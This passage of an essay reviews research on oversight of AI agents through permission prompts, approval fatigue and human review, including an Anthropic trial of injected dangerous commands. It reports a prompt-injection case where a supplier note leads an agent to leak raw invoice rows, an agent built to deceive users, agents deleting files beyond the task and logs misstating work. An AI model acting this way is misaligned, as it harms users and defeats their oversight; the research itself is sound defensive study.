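If the reviewer refuses an action that the user wants, the user can select it from a list and approve it for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

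OpenAI warns that Auto-review can make mistakes and that it evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. An agent that deletes the wrong file inside its own workspace wouldn't trigger a review.

### Predicting permission from earlier choices

Auto mode and Auto-review mainly interpret what the user has asked for. A reviewer could also use the user's past decisions to predict what they would allow. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) tested this with 205 people in the United States, who were asked to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant requested, participants could always share it, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it.

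The prediction system gave a language model each person's earlier choices and some personal details, along with recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. It then predicted answers it hadn't seen:

| Predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, with the user's full history | 85.1% |
| Only the most confident 25.9% | 94.4% |
| All, with answers from one to four earlier tasks | 77.7% |
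| All, with no earlier answers | 66.9% |

In the data, 69% of the answers were "always share", so a system that always predicted yes would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the prediction system was without any history. But the always-yes system would have shared everything people wanted to withhold. With a full history, the prediction system wrongly granted access in 15.2% of the cases where the user had chosen "never".

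When the system predicted yes, it was right 92.8% of the time. In the earlier worked example, this would be enough to act without asking if a mistake did 5 units of harm (a threshold of 0.60), but not if it did 40 (a threshold of 0.95). Sharing sensitive data usually belongs in the more harmful case.

These figures also leave out more than half of the decisions, because Wu, Yang and colleagues scored predictions only against participants' "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of requests for necessary data and "never" for 10.7%. For the remaining 55.5%, they wanted the assistant to ask again next time.

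Predictions can also repeat a user's mistakes. When participants wrongly thought a task required certain data, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A system that learned from those answers would share too much.

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype programming agent that checks in less often if the user usually approves. In a test with simulated users, a user who had approved 95% of earlier requests no longer had to approve low-risk plans, but the agent still checked in on high-risk work.

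### Whether a predicted yes is consent

One argument for treating a predicted yes as consent is that people can consent to many things at once. A director who authorizes an assistant to sign routine orders has consented to orders she never sees. Likewise, a manager who turns on auto mode arguably consents to whatever the reviewer approves within the limits she accepted. People also infer permission from past behavior. A colleague who has borrowed the same stapler every week for a year probably doesn't need to ask again.

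Opponents can repeat the earlier objection to Horvitz's rule, that predicting consent isn't the same as obtaining it. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. The objection is especially strong when a prediction relies on other people's choices. Wu, Yang and colleagues built a system that could make a prediction for someone with no history, using details such as her age and education, and such a prediction hardly seems to count as her own consent.

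The argument from delegation is convincing when the user has chosen to delegate. But when Anthropic changed the default, Claude Code users who had never chosen a mode received a notice, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. Someone who dismissed the notice without reading it has delegated less clearly than someone who compared the modes and picked one.

The user also needs to be able to see what she has delegated and take it back. The Claude chatbot did not meet this requirement when it created the unapproved email draft. Michael and Roesner also criticize two research systems that turn individual decisions into lasting policies without giving users a way to prevent or reverse this.

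Delegation can't cover decisions the user has kept for herself. If she answers "yes, but ask me next time", the agent should ask next time, even if it can predict her answer perfectly. It can still hold back if it predicts she would say no, because it doesn't need her consent to leave her data where it is.

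## Do people keep paying attention to repeated prompts?

A user who answers "yes, but ask me next time" presumably intends to think about the next request too, but she may have stopped doing so by the fiftieth. People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Users who have answered many requests from an agent may review later ones less carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. Habituation can cause this, but so can tiredness or a reasonable expectation that the next request will be as harmless as the previous ones.

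Most of the research is older than today's agents. Between 2006 and 2019, researchers studied how people respond to consent dialogs, browser warnings and phone permissions. Software companies have since redesigned many of these, so the exact percentages are out of date. But the same questions apply to agents, such as whether a new design keeps people's attention and whether people behave in an experiment as they normally would.

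### Consent dialogs that resemble licence agreements

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Some versions asked politely, and some had buttons worded to suggest that the user was free to refuse. Such wording reduced consent, although research in social psychology had suggested it would increase it.

Böhme and Köpsell argue that many users answered out of habit. People had clicked through many licence agreements, the legal texts they must accept before using a program, and the more a dialog resembled one, the more blindly they accepted it. To distinguish considered answers from automatic ones, the researchers looked at how long users took to answer and whether they opened the online help.

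Neither answer was a mistake, so the experiment can't measure how often people catch mistakes. Someone who accepted within a second may have wanted to accept anyway. But if a user's answer depends on how much the dialog looks like a licence agreement, that answer is weak evidence of what she wants.

### Five days in a scanner and three weeks on a phone

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people's attention to warnings recovered between sessions on different days. In the first of two experiments, 15 people each lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day for five days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, with an added symbol, a red background,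 or an animation that made them jiggle or grow.

Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as warnings repeated within a session. Participants' eyes also rested on fewer points, down from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. It fell more slowly for warnings that changed.

These measurements don't show that anyone made worse decisions. People may need fewer glances to understand a warning they know well. Also, few people see 160 warnings in 15 minutes.

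The second experiment therefore measured decisions. For three working weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps a day from an app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Before each download, the students saw a list of the permissions the app requested. The researchers told them to refuse any app whose list included permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions, and the researchers warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

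At first, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, and those who saw a changing design refused 76%. In the study's statistical model, each further warning reduced the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. The effect of a single warning was small, but the average student saw 71 warnings. Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after a break of at least a day, although the evidence for this was weaker.

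The students still cared about the permissions. At the end, they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6.0 out of 7 on average, and the safe ones at 2.0. But the researchers had checked that the apps were harmless, so students may have learned that ignoring the warnings had no bad consequences. Refusing an app also meant finding another before they could finish the day's task. Both factors would reduce refusals even if students read every word. However, they would affect both groups, so attention is a more likely reason that the students with the changing design did 21 percentage points better.

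An agent's developer could vary the look of its prompts too. The experiment suggests that this would slow habituation but not prevent it, since students who saw the changing design were still installing about a quarter of the risky apps by the end.

### Habituation to ordinary notifications

The office manager also sees calendar alerts, cookie notices and software update prompts. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested whether habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to a security warning people haven't seen before.

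Researchers paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a notification reported the participant's score, and they had to click "continue". A browser warning replaced the first notification for some participants and the fifteenth for others, who had already dismissed 14.

There were four kinds of warning, two of which looked much like the notifications. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people dismiss in order to continue. The odds that Vance and colleagues report imply roughly these rates:

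| Warning | Similar to the notifications? | Click-through rate, seen first | Click-through rate, after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website asks for the user's location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Website asks to install a browser add-on | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Saving a program file | No | 3% | 3% |
| Opening a spreadsheet that can run code | No | 13% | 8% |

The fall for the spreadsheet warning was small enough to be due to chance. The rise for the add-on warning only just passed a one-sided statistical test, so the location warning provides the strongest evidence.

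Vance and colleagues also checked whether participants were getting tired. Some saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they responded no faster after 14 notifications than at the start, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that similar appearance was the cause, because the four warnings also differed in content. People may have been wary of saving an unknown program however the warning looked.

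Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) reported three more experiments under the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings*, two in the field and one with brain imaging. Habituation again carried over from notifications to warnings, but less so when the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. The researchers argue that the process is unconscious, so it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification when they think about it.

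An approval card that looks like every other pop-up may therefore get little attention even the first time the manager sees it. A developer could make the most serious prompts look different, or require a different response, such as typing the payment amount instead of clicking a button. This would probably work only if the agent used such prompts rarely, because people can get used to typing amounts too.

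### Browser warnings that people heeded

Evidence from real browsers is more encouraging. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome to measure how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in everyday use. Malware warnings warned of sites that might install malicious software, phishing warnings warned of sites that try to trick people, for example into giving away passwords, and SSL warnings appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's identity.

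| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people turned back from more than three-quarters of the malware and phishing warnings. The data came only from users who had agreed to share it, and Akhawe and Felt thought these users might be less cautious than average. If so, the true click-through rates would be even lower.

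Users clicked through SSL warnings more often, especially in Chrome, but many of those warnings may have been false alarms. A badly configured website triggers the same warning as an attacker, and a user who knows the site may be right to continue. By contrast, nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct.

The gap between the browsers also shows how hard these rates are to interpret. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox, which would warn her about the second site only once, but 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its users could not choose whether to turn back. They estimated that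 this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

The design of a warning also affects how often people click through it. When Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues put a copy of the Firefox warning into Chrome, the click-through rate fell from 67.9% to 56.1% (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014). Adding a drawing of a policeman to Chrome's own warning didn't help. Requiring a second click made little difference, since 98% of the people who made the first click past the copied warning also made the second. This is a reason to doubt that following "Allow" with "Are you sure?" would make an agent's users more careful.

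Felt and colleagues also found some evidence against habituation. The click-through rate stayed steady over the ten-day experiment, including among people who saw the warning more than once. For *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings as they encountered them. People gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning, depending on the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that prevented good decisions.

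People can't reliably report their own habituation, though, if it is largely unconscious. Someone who dismissed a warning automatically may still give a sensible reason when asked. The steady click-through rate avoids this problem because it measures behavior, but ten days may be too short for habituation to develop when people see few warnings. In Akhawe and Felt's data, copies of Chrome that showed any SSL warnings showed an average of 3.7 in just over a month, while the students in the phone experiment saw more than that every day.

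The browser studies and the phone experiment may therefore both be right. People can keep heeding a warning that appears a few times a month and is usually correct. An agent's confirmation prompts appear much more often, usually for actions the user wants. In this respect, they are more like Chrome's SSL warnings, which people mostly clicked through, than its malware warnings.

Even with SSL warnings, people didn't respond the same way every time. In Chrome, they continued after 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer, the most common kind, but after 57.4% of those about expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work. In Firefox, a fifth of those who continued also cleared a box that would have made the browser remember their choice, so they had evidently given the warning some thought.

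### The trial with 1,053 testers

For the trial that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its reviewing model.

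The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the reviewing model caught 89%. From the totals and the number of commands that only one of them blocked, it is possible to work out the full comparison:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the model, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than the model alone. The testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the model missed (5%), a smaller share than they caught overall. A person who reviews everything a model has already allowed may therefore add little protection, at least if she reviews it as these testers did.

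Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model's catch rate didn't change. Approval fatigue would explain the fall, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, since someone who clicks "Allow" without reading gets through more prompts in an hour. Anthropic didn't publish how many testers saw the dangerous command at each stage, or whether it randomized when the command appeared.

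With over a thousand testers, chance has little effect on the 13.6% figure. The setting is a bigger problem, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files in a test environment. A careful person might read such a command, decide it could do no harm there, and approve it.

Earlier studies of browser warnings had the same difficulty. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to complete the task. In another, by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. The testers in Anthropic's trial might similarly have caught more if the files had been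 their own. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, which would make 13.6% too high.

The dangerous commands may also have been easy for the model to recognise. They were clearly dangerous, and because they suddenly replaced ordinary requests, they probably had little to do with the user's task. The model did slightly worse, at 83%, on the real overreach in Anthropic's March test. Anthropic also didn't publish how many harmless commands the model blocked in the trial, so part of its advantage may come from blocking too much.

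Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to explain. Still, the trial is much better evidence that hurried people miss dangerous commands than it is of the share programmers miss in their own work.

### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. At the least, it shows that they don't accept everything the agent asks them to approve.

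Users may also have reason to reject plans more often than single commands. A plan involves many choices, and a user may reject it because she wants the work done in a different order, even if no step is dangerous. She also sees it at a natural pause, before the agent starts changing anything. A single command is usually a step towards something she has already asked for. She would probably reject more plans even if she paid equal attention to both.

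The 3% figure is also hard to reconcile with the trial. If users denied only unwanted requests and caught 13.6% of them, about 22% of all requests would have to be unwanted to produce a 3% rejection rate, which seems far too many. Programmers may catch a larger share of mistakes in their own projects, or they may deny many harmless requests because they prefer another approach.

### Why people miss rare dangers

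Even early in their sessions, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Habituation during the session can't explain much of this, because they had seen few prompts by then. Some habituation may have carried over from prompts they had seen elsewhere, but research on visual search suggests another cause.

In these experiments, people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a suitcase. They miss the target more often when it is rare. When weapons are common, people expect to find one and keep looking. When almost every suitcase is harmless, they tend to stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a weapon.

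Needing stronger evidence can be reasonable. Suppose half of all unwanted payments go to unfamiliar accounts, but only 5% of wanted ones do, and the manager sees a payment going to an unfamiliar account. If half of the payments her agent proposes are unwanted, there is a 91% chance that this one is unwanted. If only one payment in 1,000 is unwanted, the chance is about 1%, and she would be wrong about 99 times out of 100 if she denied the payment. It may still be worth a phone call to check, but if she has to choose between "Allow" and "Deny", she will probably allow it.

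The phone experiment and Anthropic's trial differed greatly in how common the dangers were:

| Experiment | How common dangerous requests were | Catch rate early | Catch rate late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps, fixed design | 37% of requests | 87% | 55% |
| Phone apps, changing design | 37% of requests | 87% | 76% |
| Claude Code trial | One per session | About 17% | About 5% |

Rarity can't explain the whole difference, because the students had memorised four permissions to refuse, while nobody had told the testers to look for dangerous commands. Still, a user of a reliable agent is much like the testers. She doesn't know what the rare mistake will look like, and she may go for weeks without seeing one.

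The two causes call for different remedies. Changing the look of a prompt should reduce habituation, but it doesn't make dangerous requests any more common. Removing the prompts for harmless actions would make dangerous requests a larger share of what the user sees. A developer could also plant fake dangerous requests and tell the user when she misses one, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that their staff check. But this would add interruptions, and a user who had just caught a fake might mistake the next real danger for a test.

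Removing harmless prompts doesn't always improve the catch rate either. In Yan's study, automated review removed eight harmless prompts, but participants who had it blocked slightly less overreach than those who had to approve every action. But overreach was common in both groups, so the study can't show what would happen if its share of requests rose from one in 1,000 to one in 20.

### When an inattentive user should be asked

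Horvitz's rule for when to ask assumed that the user always answers correctly, but she may approve every action she wants and reject only a share *c* of those she doesn't. The values are again 10 for a wanted action, −40 for an unwanted one and −2 for an interruption, and *p* is still the probability that she wants the action.

Asking about a wanted action is still worth 10 − 2 = 8. Asking about an unwanted one always costs her the interruption, and she also suffers the loss of 40 whenever she fails to catch it. It is therefore worth −2 − 40(1 − *c*), and

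EU(ask) = 8*p* + (1 − *p*) × [−2 − 40(1 − *c*)].

Doing nothing is worth 0, so asking is better than doing nothing when

*p* > (42 − 40*c*) / (50 − 40*c*).

Acting without asking is worth 50*p* − 40, as before. Asking is better than acting when

*p* < 1 − 1/(20*c*).

If *c* is 0.6, the agent should ask only when *p* is between about 0.69 and 0.92.

| Catch rate | Do nothing when *p* is below | Ask when *p* is between | Act when *p* is above |
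|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.56 and 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.69 and 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.76 and 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 25% or less | 0.80 | Never | 0.80 |

The two limits meet at 0.80 when the catch rate is 25%. At lower catch rates, asking is never the best option. All the catch rates in Anthropic's trial were below 25%. In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of overreach, which is close to the 60% row.

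Most of the change is at the lower limit. If an agent thinks there is an even chance that the manager wants an email sent, asking her is worth 3 if she catches every mistake but −5 if she catches only 60%, in which case the agent would do better to leave the email as a draft. An inattentive user is therefore a poor safeguard when the agent is most unsure.

The same calculation works for other values. If *B* is the benefit of a wanted action, *L* the loss from an unwanted one and *h* the harm from an interruption, asking can be the best option only when

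*c* > *h*/*B* + *h*/*L*.

In the example, the minimum catch rate is 2/10 + 2/40 = 0.25. Raising the possible loss from 40 to 4,000 lowers it only to about 0.20. In the argument for mandatory approval, even a user who caught a tenth of mistakes was worth asking when the potential harm was large enough, because that argument compared asking only with acting. An agent can also do nothing, which avoids the loss entirely, whereas a user with a low catch rate will approve most of the harmful actions.

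Raising the task's value has a bigger effect. If the action is worth 100 when the user wants it, with a possible loss of 40, asking can be the best option with a catch rate as low as 7%, because doing nothing would give up a large benefit. The result also depends on valuing doing nothing at 0, which may be too high. If the agent doesn't pay a bill and the manager forgets it, she may owe a late fee.

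These calculations suggest that a developer who adds prompts for safety should first find out how many mistakes the prompts catch. They don't affect the argument that some decisions belong to the user, whether or not she makes them well.

### How each prompt can weaken the next

The calculation also treats *c* as fixed, but prompting users can lower it. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, Böhme and Grossklags (2011) describe human attention as a scarce resource and argue that every unnecessary prompt harms everything else that needs the same attention. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone other than whoever causes it, as with factory smoke.

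Suppose one extra prompt lowers the catch rate by *d* for each of the next *N* prompts. If each of those has a probability 1 − *p* of being unwanted and a possible loss of *L*, the expected harm from the extra prompt is

*d* × *N* × (1 − *p*) × *L*,

in addition to the interruption itself.

In Anthropic's trial, the catch rate was 12 points lower after about 50 prompts. If the prompts caused the whole difference, *d* is roughly 0.24 points per prompt. Suppose 50 more prompts are to come and 1% of them are for unwanted actions. If each unwanted action would do 40 units of harm, an extra prompt now adds only about 0.05 to the expected loss, much less than the 2 for the interruption. If each would do 4,000, it adds 4.8. An unnecessary question about filing a newsletter could then do more harm by making the user less attentive to later prompts about payments or deletions than by interrupting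 them.

This estimate is crude, and attention partly recovers after a break. But other experiments also found that attention falls with repetition. In an online study that Vance and colleagues summarise in their 2018 paper, showing a dialog more often led to a threefold fall in the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it.

Böhme and Grossklags also argue that developers have incentives to use too much of people's attention. The company that adds a prompt may benefit from it, while most of the lost attention affects other software. One remedy they discuss is a tax on attention, which, like a pollution tax, would charge whoever interrupts the user for the harm to everyone else.

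Nobody can easily collect such a tax across every program on the manager's computer, but a company could apply the idea inside its own product. It might limit an agent's prompts per day, so that a developer who wants to ask about archiving has to give up a question about something else. Payments and permanent deletions would need an exemption, or the agent could run out of prompts before the action that most needed one. The limit also wouldn't cover cookie notices, calendar alerts or another company's agent, which can still make her less attentive before this agent asks about a payment.

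## Can people judge an action from what the prompt shows?

A user can read a prompt carefully and still not understand what she is approving. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether users paid attention to and understood the screens that listed an app's permissions before installation. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, few users did either.

A better design might get the attention of someone who ignores a permission screen, but it won't help someone who reads "full network access" and doesn't know what this lets the app do. The students in Vance and colleagues' phone experiment had passed a quiz on the permissions they were supposed to refuse, so most of their mistakes were probably lapses of attention. The people who couldn't explain why Windows Vista was showing them a prompt had a comprehension problem.

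Agents make prompts harder to understand. An Android permission meant much the same thing in every app, so users could learn it once. An agent may propose a command the user has never seen, and whether it is harmful can depend on a file the prompt doesn't show or on something the agent did earlier.

### Commands that hide their effects

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent run without approval.) Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest covered demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

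Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. The user had let actions run automatically in 80 of them, and the approval prompt was uninformative in 31. A few involved both. Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are connected, because people who face hundreds of prompts they can't interpret tend to start allowing everything.

One of the uninformative prompts asked the user to approve "python3 setup.py". This command runs a program called setup.py but, like "make clean", doesn't show what will happen. In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". That symbol also stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the directory instead. Showing the exact command beforehand would have helped only a user who knew what the symbol meant.

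Longer commands can be hard to follow even when nothing is hidden. In an example from Codex, the user asked the agent to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The prompt also had an option to turn off future confirmations for "sed -i", a command for editing files. A user who chose this option to save time could be allowing the agent to edit other files without asking.

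These reports can't show how often prompts fail, because someone who notices a harmful command and denies it has little reason to report it. User review was also a less common cause than the model's own mistakes (168 reports) or failures in the software around it (218).

One remedy is to let people review what a command did to their files before the changes become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a prototype, YoloFS, that lets an agent run its commands but keeps the changes separate from the user's real files. The user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. A user who doesn't know that "~" means her home directory can still see that directory in the list of deletions.

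The agent can use the same list to check its own work. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, but YoloFS still held them for the user to review. This approach works only for effects that software can hold back. Reading a password cannot be undone, so YoloFS has to prompt the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

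### An approved recipient and a forbidden file

In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The prompt looks harmless because every part of the request is acceptable. The user has allowed the agent to send files, has approved the auditor as a recipient, and is expecting a report. The name "report.csv" doesn't show whether the file contains totals or rows. To see the problem, she has to connect her original limit, the step in which the agent built the file, and the message it is about to send, but a conventional prompt shows her only the message.

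Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action permitted on its own completes a workflow that the user prohibited. By contrast, if the agent tried to email the wrong person, the user could spot the mistake from the address alone.

Opening the attachment would help here, since the user could tell rows of invoices from totals. It wouldn't help in every case, because a list of customers can look the same whether the agent copied it from a public directory or a confidential database. The user may therefore need to know where the contents came from.

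The researchers designed a prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows this history. Software records what the agent actually does, instead of relying on the agent's description. When the agent creates a file, the file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it:

history of new file ⊇ history of input 1 ∪ history of input 2 ∪ …

This rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps an input in the history even if the agent copied nothing from it. But it isn't enough to settle the invoice case, because the totals the user wants to send also come from the raw invoices. The software must also record whether the agent added up the rows or copied them.

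The prompt then shows the user's original instruction, the pending action and the statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". She can open the recorded steps that support this statement. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so she still has to compare the action with her instruction.

### The experiment with four prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested this design on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about unsafe ones. This gave 960 decisions.

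| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With the user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

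The catch rate rose from 45% with the short description to about 76% with the organised prompt. Most of the improvement came from adding information, which reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Unsafe approvals were another 8.3 points lower when the same information was organised. After adjustment for task type, task length and decision order, the estimated reduction from organising was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The organised prompt may be better than a log, or it may make no difference.

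The additional information had drawbacks. The median decision took twice as long with the organised prompt as with the short description, and participants rated the work as more demanding. They also refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 10 with the short description. With only 20 people per prompt, that increase could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would annoy users.

The comparison may also overstate how much the log would help the user who set the task. The two shorter prompts left out her instructions, but she wrote "summary totals only" herself and might remember it. She is less likely to remember it the longer the task runs.

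Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is far more than most users would see. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people make mistakes at the same rates as in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the organised prompt would stop about three more unsafe requests, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. That might be worthwhile for payments but not for calendar entries. People would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds if unsafe requests were rare.

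Some violations were hard to see even with the best prompt. When a violation depended on a connection across several earlier steps, participants approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the organised prompt and the same number with the log. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a connection, and that a diagram might work better.

### People overseeing agents

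The volunteers in that experiment only had to review requests, and people trying to get their own work done may notice less. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online and gave them everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or dealing with email. Each person did three of nine tasks with an agent the researchers had set up to deceive them. Some people saw only a disclaimer at the start, some saw a reminder with every answer, and others got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious.

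Three-quarters of people missed the deception even with the strongest warning, an interrupting alert. The share who noticed a risk was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20.0% with reminders and 25.0% with interrupting alerts, or 14.1% overall. These percentages include people who were merely unsure whether something was wrong. The paper gives conflicting group sizes (101, 103 and 99 in one place, 183, 60 and 60 in another), so the differences between the groups are less reliable than they look.

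The alerts worked much better for some tasks than for others:

| Task | Noticed a risk with a disclaimer | Noticed a risk with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Planning travel | 7.9% | 15% |
| Managing email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to how hard it was to check the agent's work. Someone can reread a cover letter in a minute, but checking a travel plan means looking at other options and prices. An alert can make the user suspicious without giving her a way to check whether she is right. Some people who missed the deception trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

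Watching an agent can also narrow what people look at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared people who used websites themselves with people who supervised an agent doing so. The websites contained 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as boxes ticked in advance. Supervision often helped. People avoided the effects of bad default settings 80% of the time when supervising an agent, compared with 33.3% when working alone. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two.

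The supervisors did better mainly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They didn't become more aware of the manipulation. When asked whether they had noticed any, they answered "no" 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people working alone. Several supervisors looked only at the product the agent had picked. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and realised they might be too small.

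The supervisors had to divide their attention between a panel showing the agent's written plan and another showing its live actions. Eight described switching back and forth, often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. With a confirmation prompt before a purchase, users don't have to keep up with live actions, but they may still see too little if the prompt shows only the product in the basket.

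Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each at a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. On another task, the agent's log recorded that it had added three items to a food order. One participant believed this, although the browser showed only two.

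The second study tested different summaries of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can have a sensible plan to check the aquarium's prices and still find the wrong ones.

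For the last study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to screenshots and websites. Participants who correctly recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider meaningful. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, because the interface ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if it wasn't.

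These participants judged finished answers, so the study doesn't measure how well people decide whether to approve pending actions. The results do suggest a risk for prompts. If an agent's software put a green tick beside "approved recipient" in the invoice example, the tick would be correct, but it could make the user more confident about sending a file she shouldn't.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether code was correct in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 36 people with at least basic programming skills supervised a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect but passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned that passing didn't guarantee correct code. Participants still resolved only 28 of 71 such defects, and for 79% of those they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5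 out of 5.

Programmers who rated themselves advanced resolved 57.1% of the defects, compared with 16.7% for beginners, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Understanding the task therefore seems to help people catch an agent's mistakes more than knowing how to use the agent does, which is a problem for people who delegate a task because they can't do it themselves.

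### What an informative prompt must contain

A user needs to be able to compare what she allowed with what is about to happen. The invoice example suggests that a prompt should contain at least four things:

| Content | In the invoice example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
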